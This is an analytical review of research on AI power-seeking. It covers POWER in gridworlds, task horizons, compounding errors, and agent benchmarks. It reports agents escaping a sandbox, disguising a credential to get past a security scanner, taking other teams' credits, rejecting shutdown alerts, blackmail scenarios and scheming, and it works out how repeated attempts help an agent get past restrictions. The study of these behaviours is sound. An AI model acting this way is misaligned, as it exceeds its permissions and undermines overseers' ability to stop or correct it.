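### POWER in a maze

In 2022, Edouard Harris and colleagues at Gladstone AI reported experiments on how POWER varies with an agent's horizon. Their agent could stay put or move in the four compass directions on a grid. Using random rewards between 0 and 1, they calculated the POWER of every cell in a 3 × 3 grid, a maze and an irregular grid of 220 cells. In the maze, they used discount factors from 0.01 to 0.99.

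For a short-sighted agent in the maze, POWER was roughly equal at all junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. For a far-sighted agent, POWER was concentrated in a few cells near the middle. Harris compares two junctions that each offer three moves and the choice to stay. Every cell is within seven steps of the central junction, while the far corner is at least ten steps from the other. The far-sighted agent had more POWER at the central junction, even though both offer the same number of actions.

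The colours in Harris's animated map run from the lowest to the highest POWER at each discount factor, so they show relative differences. They don't show that a patient agent has more to gain from moving to the centre. In the 3 × 3 grid, an agent that considers only the next step has a POWER of ¾ in a corner, where it has three choices, and ⅚ in the centre, where it has five. As γ approaches 1, both values approach 9/10, because the agent can reach the best cell from anywhere and the time it takes to get there hardly matters. The gap therefore disappears, as Turner and colleagues' bound on reversible moves implies. Patience makes choices matter more when they can't be undone, but the agent can undo every move in the maze.

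Harris and colleagues also put two agents in the same world, one representing a human and the other a more capable AI. When the agents had unrelated goals, positions useful to one tended to be bad for the other. In one case, a far-sighted AI valued being able to trap the human in a dead-end corridor. To trap the human, the AI had to stand at the mouth of the corridor, which limited its own movements, and in that case it had more POWER elsewhere. These results come from optimal agents with random goals in small grids, so they show what would be useful to such agents but not what training would produce.

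### Smaller time steps

An agent with discount factor γ looks ahead about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so shorter steps shorten its horizon in clock time unless γ rises. If each step lasts one second and γ is 0.99, halving the step length cuts the horizon from 100 seconds to 50, and raising γ to √0.99, or about 0.995, restores it. In general, dividing each step into m equal parts requires a discount factor of γ^(1/m) to keep the same horizon.

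In the passage example, halving the length of each time step turns 20 steps into 40. With nine rooms and the discount factor γ left at 0.99, the share of goals that favour staying on falls from 82.7% to 76.8%. Raising γ to 0.995 brings it back to 82.7%. Shorter time steps can therefore make an agent appear less inclined to avoid shutdown, when in fact the designer has accidentally made it less patient.

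Developers often train language models without discounting later rewards within an episode, the stretch of activity over which training adds up the reward. In that case, counting tokens or whole commands as steps doesn't change the horizon, because the episode ends at the same point either way.

### Searching for plans

An agent that can choose among k actions at each step has kᵈ possible plans of d steps. With four actions, there are about a trillion plans of twenty steps. Doubling the actions to eight multiplies this by about a million, so an agent that checks every plan needs far more computation when its action space is richer.

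A better planner merges plans that lead to the same state. On the open grid with four moves, an agent can reach only 441 cells in exactly twenty steps, and the planner needs to store only the best way to reach each one. Ten copies of every action would give the planner ten times as many moves to check from each cell, but would not add any cells. Merging works less well if the goal depends on the whole history.

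Planning with multi-step actions also extends an agent's reach. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh set out the standard framework in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999). They called a multi-step action an "option" and defined it by the states in which it can start, the policy the agent follows while it runs, and the probability that it stops in each state. "Go to the mailroom" could be an option made of hundreds of small wheel movements. In their four-room example, options that led to the doorways let planning advance room by room instead of cell by cell.

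If each multi-step action lasts 50 small steps, a task of 1,000 small steps takes only 20 decisions. With four choices per decision, the number of possible plans falls from about 10⁶⁰² to about a trillion. Nearly all the omitted plans are useless, but the agent may lose a good one if its multi-step actions don't include the right movements. The designer also has to keep discounting by the number of small steps, because applying γ = 0.99 once per decision would make the agent look 50 times further ahead in clock time.

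A planner can find routes that random exploration would almost never find. When only one of forty moves works at each of the ten steps to the master key, random attempts succeed about once in 10¹⁶. If the robot has an accurate model of the building and a wrong move sends it back to the start, it can find the route before taking a step by checking forty moves from each of ten positions, or 400 in all. Finer actions therefore barely slow the planner down.

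This makes it less reassuring that a dangerous route never came up in training. If the robot learned in training to pursue a goal and predict the effects of its actions, it could work out the route later, and no penalty would have discouraged that particular route. However, a long plan depends on accurate predictions. If the robot has an independent 95% chance of correctly predicting the result of each of 20 decisions, the whole plan works as predicted only 36% of the time. The robot can recover much of this loss by checking the result of each decision and planning again, unless one of its mistakes is irreversible.

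### Repetition and compounding errors

Suppose an agent follows its rules at 99.9% of steps, and its errors are independent. Its chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.99% compliance, the chance is about 90%. A failure rate that looks negligible in a short test can therefore matter a lot on a long task, even if the agent never plans ahead and has no tendency to seek power.

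Dividing the same activity into more steps leads to more violations only if each extra decision adds its own risk of error. If an analyst merely counts each pair of steps as one, the task has 500 steps and compliance per step falls to 99.8%, but 37% of tasks still pass.

Errors may also be far from independent. An agent may break a restriction every time it comes up or never, depending on whether it understands the restriction. In an extreme case, the agent errs at every step of one task in a thousand and nowhere else. Its average compliance is still 99.9% per step, but 99.9% of its tasks have no errors.

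Success rates on software tasks cluster in this way, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a set of measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR runs an agent six times on each task. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been an independent coin toss, only about 3% of the tasks would have given the same result six times. These results suggest that success depends a lot on the task, though they cover repeated attempts and not the steps within one attempt. Errors within an attempt could also reinforce each other, because a language model reads its own earlier output and may build on a mistake.

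Self-correction helps if the agent notices a violation and can still undo it. If it reverses nine in ten violations, the rate of lasting violations falls from 0.1% to 0.01% per step, and 90% of 1,000-step tasks end without one. But the agent can't take back a payment or a leaked password, and it won't correct something it doesn't regard as a mistake. An agent trying to get around a restriction will also correct its failed attempts to do so.

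Repetition then helps the agent. If each independent attempt to get past a restriction has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an agent that makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Long tasks are hard when every step has to go right, but they make it easier to do something that has to work only once. A richer action space can help by giving the agent different things to try, since repeating the same failed command a thousand times would probably achieve little.

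### Long tasks and goals beyond the episode

An agent can carry out a long task without having a goal that extends beyond it. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) makes this distinction by defining an episode as the period over which training directly pushes the agent to care about the consequences of its actions. A beyond-episode goal is about what happens after that period. Carlsmith warns that an episode can be longer than developers assume. For example, if training somehow rewards a chatbot for effects on later conversations, the episode is longer than one conversation.

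Suppose each of the robot's training episodes lasts one evening. A robot that wants to sort as many letters as possible tonight has a reason to avoid the off switch until the evening ends, but no reason to care whether engineers retrain it tomorrow. A robot that wants to maximise the letters it ever sorts may behave well tonight so that the engineers leave its goal alone. Carlsmith argues that this kind of scheming requires a goal that extends beyond the episode. Lengthening the episode to a week would not give the robot a reason to care about what happens after that week.

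Longer episodes can still encourage power-seeking within the episode. Suppose the robot sorts one letter per step and can double its speed by taking 100 steps to fetch a second arm from a storeroom. In an episode of 150 steps, fetching the arm would cut its total from 150 letters to 100. In an episode of 1,000 steps, it would raise the total from 1,000 to 1,800. Fetching the arm increases the total in any episode longer than 200 steps, so training would reinforce it there. If a new action let the robot fetch the arm in ten steps, doing so would increase the total in any episode longer than 20 steps. A more powerful action can therefore have some of the same effect as a longer task.

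Whether training produces beyond-episode goals is a separate question. Carlsmith discusses the possibility that they arise by default, because an agent that learns to value sorted letters may never learn to value only tonight's letters. But training penalises an agent whenever it gives up reward tonight for the sake of tomorrow. This should weaken beyond-episode goals that affect behaviour in training, but the penalty never arises if the agent never faces such a trade-off, or if it expects good behaviour tonight to serve its later goal. This uncertainty is one reason that proposals to train agents only on short tasks can't rely on task length alone.

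### The case against long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, consider an agent that aims to maximise its reward and plans over long periods far more effectively than people can. They argue that if people may withhold that reward, the agent has a strong incentive to take them out of the loop when it gets the chance. They say similar incentives apply to long-term planning agents in general, including those built without reinforcement learning.

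They also doubt that testing can solve the problem. A sufficiently capable agent could recognise a test and behave well until it had a real opportunity to misbehave, and giving it one to find out would be dangerous. They therefore propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and tightly control the resources needed to build them.

The argument is most persuasive for an agent that actually maximises reward over a long future. Turner objects that reward functions are not goals, and a language model that works for a week may be following its instructions one step at a time or pursuing a goal that ends with the task. Thorstad points out that an agent with firm values might reject a takeover plan even if it could make one. Neither objection shows that a particular system is safe or resolves Cohen and colleagues' worry about testing an agent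 that does have a long-term goal.

A ban would also have to define which agents it covers. The same language model can answer one question or work for days, depending on the software around it, and a model with no explicit planning algorithm can still write itself a plan. A legal limit on planning would therefore have to depend partly on what an agent can accomplish, which is hard to measure.

### How long are the tasks that agents can do?

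METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure how long a task an agent can complete. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, fits a curve that predicts an agent's success from that time, and finds the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that METR's estimate rose from three hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. But the margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using.

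The horizon measures difficulty, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work alone for 12 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. We therefore can't convert the horizon into a number of steps and apply the 99.9% calculation. METR also wouldn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Its longer tasks are more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

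The growth of the time horizon seems more certain than its exact length. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a new set of tasks, most results fell within the earlier margins of error. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

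Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and gives little information about reliability. This is a strong objection to using the horizon to predict which jobs agents can take over. It is less reassuring about power-seeking, because an agent that got round a restriction in half of its attempts would be very dangerous.

Agents also do worse on real work than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

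In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses such company data to calculate that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. METR put the same measure at four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026. Part of the gap arises because METR bases its task times on generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may work up to ten times as fast. Naam thinks the rest reflects the messiness of real work, and that the gap is growing.

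METR has since extended its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving on tasks that a computer can check, but they were weaker where the work required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, although newer models came closer than those from a year earlier.

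Gaining influence over an organisation probably resembles these open-ended tasks more than it resembles coding, so horizons measured on software tasks may overstate how well agents can plan for it. Breaking out of a sandbox is closer to coding, because the agent can tell at once whether an attempt has worked.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a general-purpose model that was built to work on its own for very long periods and made available to some employees. In one internal evaluation, the model had to speed up the training of a small language model. It was told to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the benchmark's own instructions said to submit them to a public GitHub repository. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent an hour looking for a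 weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted the results publicly.

Earlier models gave up on the submission when the sandbox blocked them. The designers had tried to prevent posting to the internet, but the persistent model found a way to do it through a long sequence of other actions. An agent with enough time may therefore be able to do more than its designers meant to allow. The model gained access it wasn't supposed to have, but apparently only to finish its task, and nothing in the account suggests that it had a further goal.

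In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised a login credential to get past the scanner and openly said that it was doing so. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time is insufficient, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something nobody would approve. The 99.9% calculation has the same limitation, since it counts violations step by step.

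OpenAI paused access to the model and built new evaluations from the incidents. It also added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can stop the session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones low-severity. It then restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention by the time of the report several weeks later.

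Some violations seem to have happened because models forgot their instructions. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept a model aligned for longer. This supports the idea that violations cluster, because a model that has forgotten a restriction is likely to break it again. Better memory wouldn't help with a model that remembers a restriction and looks for a way around it, as the model that disguised the credential did.

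The comparison with earlier models doesn't isolate the effect of longer tasks, because the new model also differed in training and probably in ability. A cleaner experiment would give the same model the same blocked task with limits of ten minutes, an hour and a day, both with and without a planning stage. If violations rose only in proportion to the number of steps, repetition would be enough to explain the increase. If the model made preparations early in the longer runs that it never made in the short ones, the extra time would have changed its plans as well as giving it more opportunities to commit violations.

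## How have language-model agents behaved when given many tools?

No published experiment seems to have measured how often the same model takes power it doesn't need as it is given more tools for the same task. Some studies vary the number of tools but measure something milder than power-seeking. Others measure power-seeking but vary the instructions, the names of the tools or whether the task can be done honestly.

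It also matters why an agent behaves as it does. It may gain power because power helps with the task, as instrumental convergence predicts. It may misread its scope and treat a forbidden action as part of the job. Or it may copy a pattern from its training text, such as a story in which a threatened machine fights back. Any of these can lead to the same command, but experiments can sometimes tell them apart. If the agent takes power for the sake of its task, it should stop when power no longer helps. If it has misread its scope, clearer instructions should stop it. If it is copying a pattern, a new name or story can change its behaviour even when the effects of its actions stay the same.

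### More tools for the same request

*OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 720 requests involving private data, in fields such as banking and healthcare. Annotators identified the smallest set of tools each request required. For example, checking a bank balance takes one call, but an agent may also fetch the customer's transaction history and card details. The models averaged about 0.7 unnecessary calls per request.

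In one experiment, the requests stayed the same while the number of available tools varied from 4 to 48. The ratio of tools called to tools needed rose to 1.97 with 24 tools and then levelled off, reaching only 2.00 with 36. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a simple model of costs. Let θ be the probability that the request needs a given tool, c₁ the cost of leaving out a needed tool and c₂ the cost of calling an unneeded one. Calling the tool costs (1 − θ)c₂ on average and leaving it out costs θc₁, so the agent should call it if

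θ > c₂/(c₁ + c₂)

If leaving out a needed tool is nine times as bad as calling an unneeded one, the threshold is 0.1. Suppose θ is 1/2 for the most relevant unneeded tool, 1/3 for the next, then 1/4 and so on. The agent will call eight unneeded tools, whether the list contains ten of them or a thousand. Zhang and colleagues offer this as a way to interpret the results and don't claim that models actually do this calculation.

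The levelling off may have a simpler cause, which is that many of the added tools were irrelevant to the task. Each field had only six tools, so the larger sets presumably included tools from other fields, and an agent with a banking request has little reason to adjust a thermostat. We therefore can't infer from this result what would happen with 48 banking tools.

Permissions had a different effect from availability. When the prompt listed exactly the tools a request needed, the ratio fell to 0.96. When the list also included unneeded tools, unnecessary calls rose roughly in proportion to the number of extras. The models may have taken permission to use a tool as a hint that it was relevant.

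The wording of the request mattered most. With precise requests, the models called almost no extra tools, but with vague ones they called 2.7 times as many as necessary, even though both kinds of request needed the same tools. Human judges considered 93% of the unneeded calls unwanted when the request was precise and 64% when it was vague. Most of the extra calls look like misreadings of the request's scope or attempts to anticipate the user's next question. They exposed private data, but the test didn't measure whether an agent would use that data to gain anything, so it is weak evidence about power-seeking.

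Mia Hopman, Jannes Elstner and colleagues (2026) studied scheming in four realistic settings where an agent could protect itself, acquire resources or guard its goals. They varied the agent's tool access, along with the model, the prompt, the stakes and the amount of oversight. Without special prompting, the agents almost never schemed, so removing tools could hardly lower the rate. The only exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which schemed 3% of the time in one setting. Prompts written to encourage agency and goal-directedness could produce high rates, but prompts taken from real agent products rarely did.

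### Refusing a transfer and making one

Another way to study the effect of the action space is to compare a model that can only talk with one that can act. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) makes this comparison using simulated bank transfers. The rules capped each transaction at $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger payment to get around the cap. Each of two models received the same prompts and rules with and without a transfer tool. The table shows how often each model made or attempted a forbidden transfer when it had the tool.

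| Request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63% | 0% |
| Describes the transfer as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claims special authority | 44% | 26% |
| Describes an emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without the tool, Llama's answers never broke the rules, and Mistral's broke them in at most 18% of cases for any type of request. Yu and colleagues conclude that access to tools is a main cause of unsafe behaviour. However, some of this difference is guaranteed, because a model without a transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer. The more informative finding is that Llama applied the rule correctly in words and then broke it in action. The models Rodríguez and colleagues tested also refused fewer harmful requests once they had tools.

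The differences between requests don't fit an instrumental explanation very well. Llama broke the limit least often in emergencies, when completing the transfer was most important. Both models broke the rules most often when the request described the transfer as an internal adjustment, which suggests that they misjudged whether the limit applied. The transfers also gave the agents no new abilities, so even a clear violation here isn't necessarily power-seeking.

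### Tools with more authority than the task needs

Choosing between tools with different privileges comes closer to power-seeking, since broader privileges let an agent affect more of its surroundings. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 tasks, each with three narrow-privilege tools and three broad-privilege ones. Any of the six could complete the task. For example, to look up a meeting, an agent could read the calendar or search an entire workspace, including emails and files. The narrow tools sometimes failed for reasons unrelated to privileges, such as a lost connection.

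Yang and colleagues measured how often an agent used a broad tool while it still had an untried narrow one. The rate was 65% for Qwen3-8B and 56% for Llama-3.1-8B, but under 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

For comparison, an agent that picked tools at random would start with a broad one half the time. If the narrow tools kept failing and the agent never picked the same tool twice, it would have a 95% chance of using a broad tool before trying all three narrow ones. The comparison is rough, because in the real test a second attempt with a narrow tool could succeed. Still, a rate of 65% doesn't necessarily mean a model prefers broad privileges.

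GPT-5.2 chose broad tools much more often after narrow ones failed. It chose a broad tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Some increase would occur by chance because fewer narrow tools remain after each attempt. For the random agent, the probability that the next new tool is broad rises from 50% to 60% to 75%. GPT-5.2's increase was much steeper, so the errors seem to have made it more likely to choose broader tools.

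Yang and colleagues also compared different kinds of excess privilege. Most models were more likely to use administrator powers or bypass a safety check than to extend an action to more users or systems. Llama-3.1-8B used administrator powers in 73% of the relevant tasks, bypassed a safety check in 74%, and extended an action to more users or systems in 28%. This fits an instrumental explanation, because administrator powers may help an agent get past an error, while affecting more users usually won't. But the agents had access to all six tools and didn't break any explicit rule by choosing a broad one.

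The experiment always used three narrow tools and three broad ones. Repeating it with three narrow tools and thirty broad ones would show whether the number of powerful options matters in itself.

### When the safe tool always fails

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) used a more extreme version of this choice. In each of 979 scenarios, an agent had tools for gathering information, a safe tool for completing its task and a harmful one that the rules prohibited. The instructions said the safe and harmful tools would both work and described the damage the harmful one would do. But the safe tool always returned an error, so the agent could finish only by breaking the rules. One group of scenarios concerned "self-proliferation", which included acquiring resources, copying oneself and dominating other agents.

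No tool had real effects, and neither do the tools in *SchemeArena* (2026), where GPT-4o writes each tool's output from the tool's description. Such simulations can show which tool a model chooses, but not whether it would have succeeded in gaining power.

Each agent received up to twelve increasingly urgent messages about things like deadlines, lost revenue or its own replacement. On average across twelve models, agents used the harmful tool in 19% of scenarios before any of these messages and in 47% by the end. In the self-proliferation scenarios, the final rate was 9% for OpenAI's o3 and 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

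GPT-4o used the harmful tool in 4.7% of scenarios before any pressure and 46.1% by the end. Sehwag and colleagues attribute the increase to pressure, but each pressure message also gave the agent another opportunity to use the tool. An agent that declined to continue received the next message, and one harmful call at any point counted as a failure. An independent 4.7% risk at each of the thirteen stages would have produced a total of 46.5% even if pressure had no effect.

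The same calculation gives 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which actually reached 78%, so repetition is unlikely to explain its increase. It gives 38% for Claude Sonnet 4, but the actual figure was 12%, probably because a model that resists a particular temptation once tends to resist it again. This clustering also means pressure may have affected GPT-4o after all. Replacing the urgent messages with twelve neutral reminders would help separate the effect of pressure from that of repetition.

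The most relevant result for action spaces is that models used a harmful tool more often when it had a harmless-sounding name. Sehwag and colleagues changed the name but kept the tool's function and the warning about its consequences. Average use rose from 47% to 64%, and for o4-mini it rose from 16% to 59%. An optimal agent would treat the two versions alike because they are equivalent actions, but language models evidently don't always do so. A developer who renames or duplicates a tool may therefore change how often a model uses it without changing what the model can do.

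This also suggests that some of the models' caution depended on alarming words, which is closer to recognising a pattern than to weighing consequences. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models directly, they said in over 99% of cases that the harmful tool was off limits, so misunderstanding the rules can't easily explain the violations.

When the models justified using it, they most often said they needed it to complete the task. That reason sounds instrumental, but it may not be the real cause. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, telling agents to justify each planned call slightly increased the number of unnecessary calls, so models can evidently justify calls they don't need to make.

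### Making the shortcut useful or useless

The best evidence about motive comes from *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), which gave ten models seven office-like tasks in a Linux terminal. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget, submitting a job under someone else's account or disabling a shutdown control. Each model attempted each task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked the final state of the system to see whether the agent had used the shortcut.

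The agents did so in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Each condition in the table covers 210 runs.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 (1.9%) |
| The same, but with monitoring | 6 (2.9%) |
| The same, but with a vague policy | 14 (6.7%) |
| The same, but with critical stakes | 4 (1.9%) |
| Critical stakes and existential framing | 3 (1.4%) |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 (8.1%) |
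| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 (0.5%) |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 (17.6%) |

The last condition raised the rate ninefold without adding any actions. The agent still had all the official tools, but they no longer led to a completed task, so it had no permitted way to reach its goal. That loss explains the increase, and counting the available actions would not have revealed it.

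Comparing the two conditions that permitted the shortcut tests fairly directly whether the agents had an instrumental motive. They used the shortcut 17 times when it was useful and once when it was useless. If they had been copying a familiar pattern regardless of its purpose, the two counts should have been closer. However, making the shortcut useless may also have made the situation resemble the familiar pattern less, so the test doesn't completely rule out imitation.

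Misunderstandings about scope seem to explain part of the difference between the clear and vague policies, but not most of the violations. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that in 83 of the 86 cases, the agent took a shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the policy or another document that set out the limits. These 69 agents had the relevant information, though they may not have understood it.

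In one blocked task, an agent had to keep a service running despite a shortage of credits. GLM-5.1 saved what it could, then took the missing 500 credits from another team and said the finance department would sort out the records later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortage and left the task unfinished. Taking the credits is resource acquisition in the ordinary sense, but GLM-5.1 took only what the task required. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that any model was planning strategically against its users.

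Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Even with the official route blocked, the agents avoided the shortcut in more than 80% of runs. Blocking the official route therefore strengthens the incentive to take the shortcut, but whether an agent takes it depends heavily on the model.

A small follow-up retested the Gemini models on the three tasks with the most violations, with the official route blocked. The models used the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, and in 4 of 18 when they also had an approved way to report that they were blocked. Here an additional action made power-seeking less common. But a reminder of the policy had the same effect, so the reporting option may have worked partly by drawing attention to the rules.

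### Shutdown, blackmail and fiction

Several well-known tests kept the available actions fixed and put the agent in a more dramatic situation. In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that its next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown script. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Some models often sabotaged the shutdown, but *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that most of the results for another twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

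Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda replied in 2025 with an analysis that, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues summarise it, indicates that ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to wording can explain much of the behaviour. A model that has to work through the problems and then learns about the shutdown must decide which takes priority. It might disable the script because it misreads its instructions and thinks the problems come first, or because it can't finish while switched off. The action is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it alone which explanation is right.

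*Revisiting the shutdown problem* also questions how far such results extend. It distinguishes the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future systems will do so when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. A model that finishes its maths problems supports the first claim, but the second needs much more evidence.

Anthropic's 2025 blackmail scenario threatens the model's continued operation and gives it a secret it could use to stop the threat, but few other effective ways to stay in operation. This resembles PropensityBench's broken safe tool, so the result is a poor guide to how often an agent would choose blackmail if it had more options. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also report that the models' behaviour in these scenarios changed with cues about whether they were in a test.

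The plot is also common in thrillers, so the models may have been imitating fiction. Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail with stories about well-behaved AIs, which suggests that imitation is part of the explanation. A model can imitate and reason instrumentally at the same time, because it may have learned from fiction that blackmail works.

The same question arose with MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 collection of text-adventure games. A model that makes an ambitious choice may be planning to win or only guessing how such stories usually continue. The games also offer a short list of choices at each point, so they test which option a model picks but not whether it would find a route to power in a large action space.

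The wording of a prompt can have a large effect even when the available actions stay the same. InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark by Yufei He and colleagues, covers behaviours such as self-replication and avoiding shutdown. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) used it to compare two short additions to the prompt, one encouraging instrumental behaviour and one discouraging it. Qwen3-30B Instruct showed such behaviour in 81.69% of cases when encouraged and 2.82% when discouraged. The difference shows how easily a prompt can steer the model, but neither figure measures what it would do by default. Experiments that add tools therefore need to keep the prompt as constant as possible, since even a new tool description adds text that could influence the model.

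### Agents that can run any command

A Linux shell offers far more actions than any of these menus. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) made seven models the administrators of a sandboxed Linux machine and gave them ten tasks in a row, such as configuring remote logins. The agents could run any command, and every task had a harmless solution. An agent would count as seeking power if, while configuring remote logins, it also added its own key to keep permanent access.

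A language model acting as judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 completed tasks for power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed on 40 of them, or 1.4% of all completed tasks. After correcting for the judge's errors, the rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To check that the judge could detect power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues told a model to acquire privileges and resist termination, and the judge flagged every one of those runs.

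The rate is far lower than in PropensityBench, although the agents had many more actions available. This shows that a huge number of possible commands needn't lead to frequent power-seeking when an agent can complete its task honestly. It doesn't show that a larger action space makes agents safer, because the studies used different models and definitions. The agents sought power more often on tasks that took them many turns. This would fit the results for failing tools and blocked routes if those tasks took longer because they were harder.

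Gemini 2.5 Pro's result seems largely due to the model misreading the scope of its task. It could see the names of later tasks and started work on them as if it had permission, inventing the details it didn't have. Azarm and colleagues describe some of this as hallucination, and say that counting it separately would have lowered the model's score.

They also tested the effect of a threat to terminate any agent that passed fewer than 70% of its tests. The judge flagged 2% of tasks (14 cases) without the threat or any mention of a review for cheating, and 1% (7 cases) with the threat alone. With so few cases, the difference may be chance, but there is no sign that the threat increased power-seeking overall. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat by going back to fix earlier tasks, openly stating that it wanted to stay above 70%. Azarm and colleagues call this self-preservation. Passing tests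 was a means to keep running, but it was also the work the agent had been assigned.

The headline figures exclude agents' refusals to stop when told, which are arguably closer to shutdown resistance. During some runs, the researchers sent a security alert with an authentication code, telling the agent to abandon its work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 rejected about 40%. Claude argued that the alert came from a user and that an attacker could have copied the code from its original instructions. GPT-5.2 asked for a signed message, which the system could not provide. Both models may have sincerely misjudged who had authority over them, or they may have found a convenient reason to continue. An alert they could verify would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that rejected the alerts only because they might be fake should then stop.

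The study could have missed some power-seeking for other reasons too. The judge did not count unnecessary use of administrator privileges if it was standard practice, and the human reviewers checked only a sample of the cases that the judge labeled harmless. The tasks were also short, at most 25 turns.

An agent can also misread its scope and seek power instrumentally in the same run. OpenAI's long-running model seems to have done both when it escaped its sandbox to post results publicly. It appears to have chosen a public destination because it mistook which instruction had priority, and it searched for a way out of the sandbox so that it could post there.

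## Can the set of actions be designed so that power-seeking is easier to avoid?

### Removing actions and permissions

OpenAI's engineers tried to keep their long-running model from posting to the internet, but it combined other actions to achieve the same effect. Removing an action helps only if the agent can't reproduce its effect with the remaining ones, which is harder to ensure in a rich action space. On the grid with four moves, the robot can finish ten steps in any of 121 cells. If the designer removes "north", the robot can no longer reach the 55 cells north of its start. On the grid with eight moves, removing "north" rules out only 20 of 441 cells, because the robot can still go north-east and then north-west. To stop it from moving north at all, the designer would have to remove all three northward moves.

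Permissions have the same weakness. A limit of $1,000 per transfer doesn't stop an agent from sending $10,000 in a day through ten transfers. A limit on the daily total can prevent this however finely the agent divides its payments, because every transfer counts toward the total.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, give two examples of limited actions: a data-centre controller that can act freely within a fixed safe range, and a computer-using agent that can't fully delete a file. They consider such limits sensible where designers know which actions are risky and the agent has few ways to reach any given outcome. A general-purpose agent usually has too many ways to reach an outcome for such limits to make sense.

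Narrower permissions can still help language-model agents. In the tests with private data, agents made about as many calls as each request needed when the prompt listed only the necessary tools. But in the office-like tasks, blocking the official route made agents far more likely to take a forbidden shortcut. So a designer who removes a payment tool should leave the agent some permitted way to finish its task, or at least to report that it can't.

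### Reversible actions and approval

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes reward design as a repeated game in which designers write a reward function, watch what the agent does and correct their mistakes. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place does little harm, but if it breaks expensive equipment, correcting the reward function won't repair the damage.

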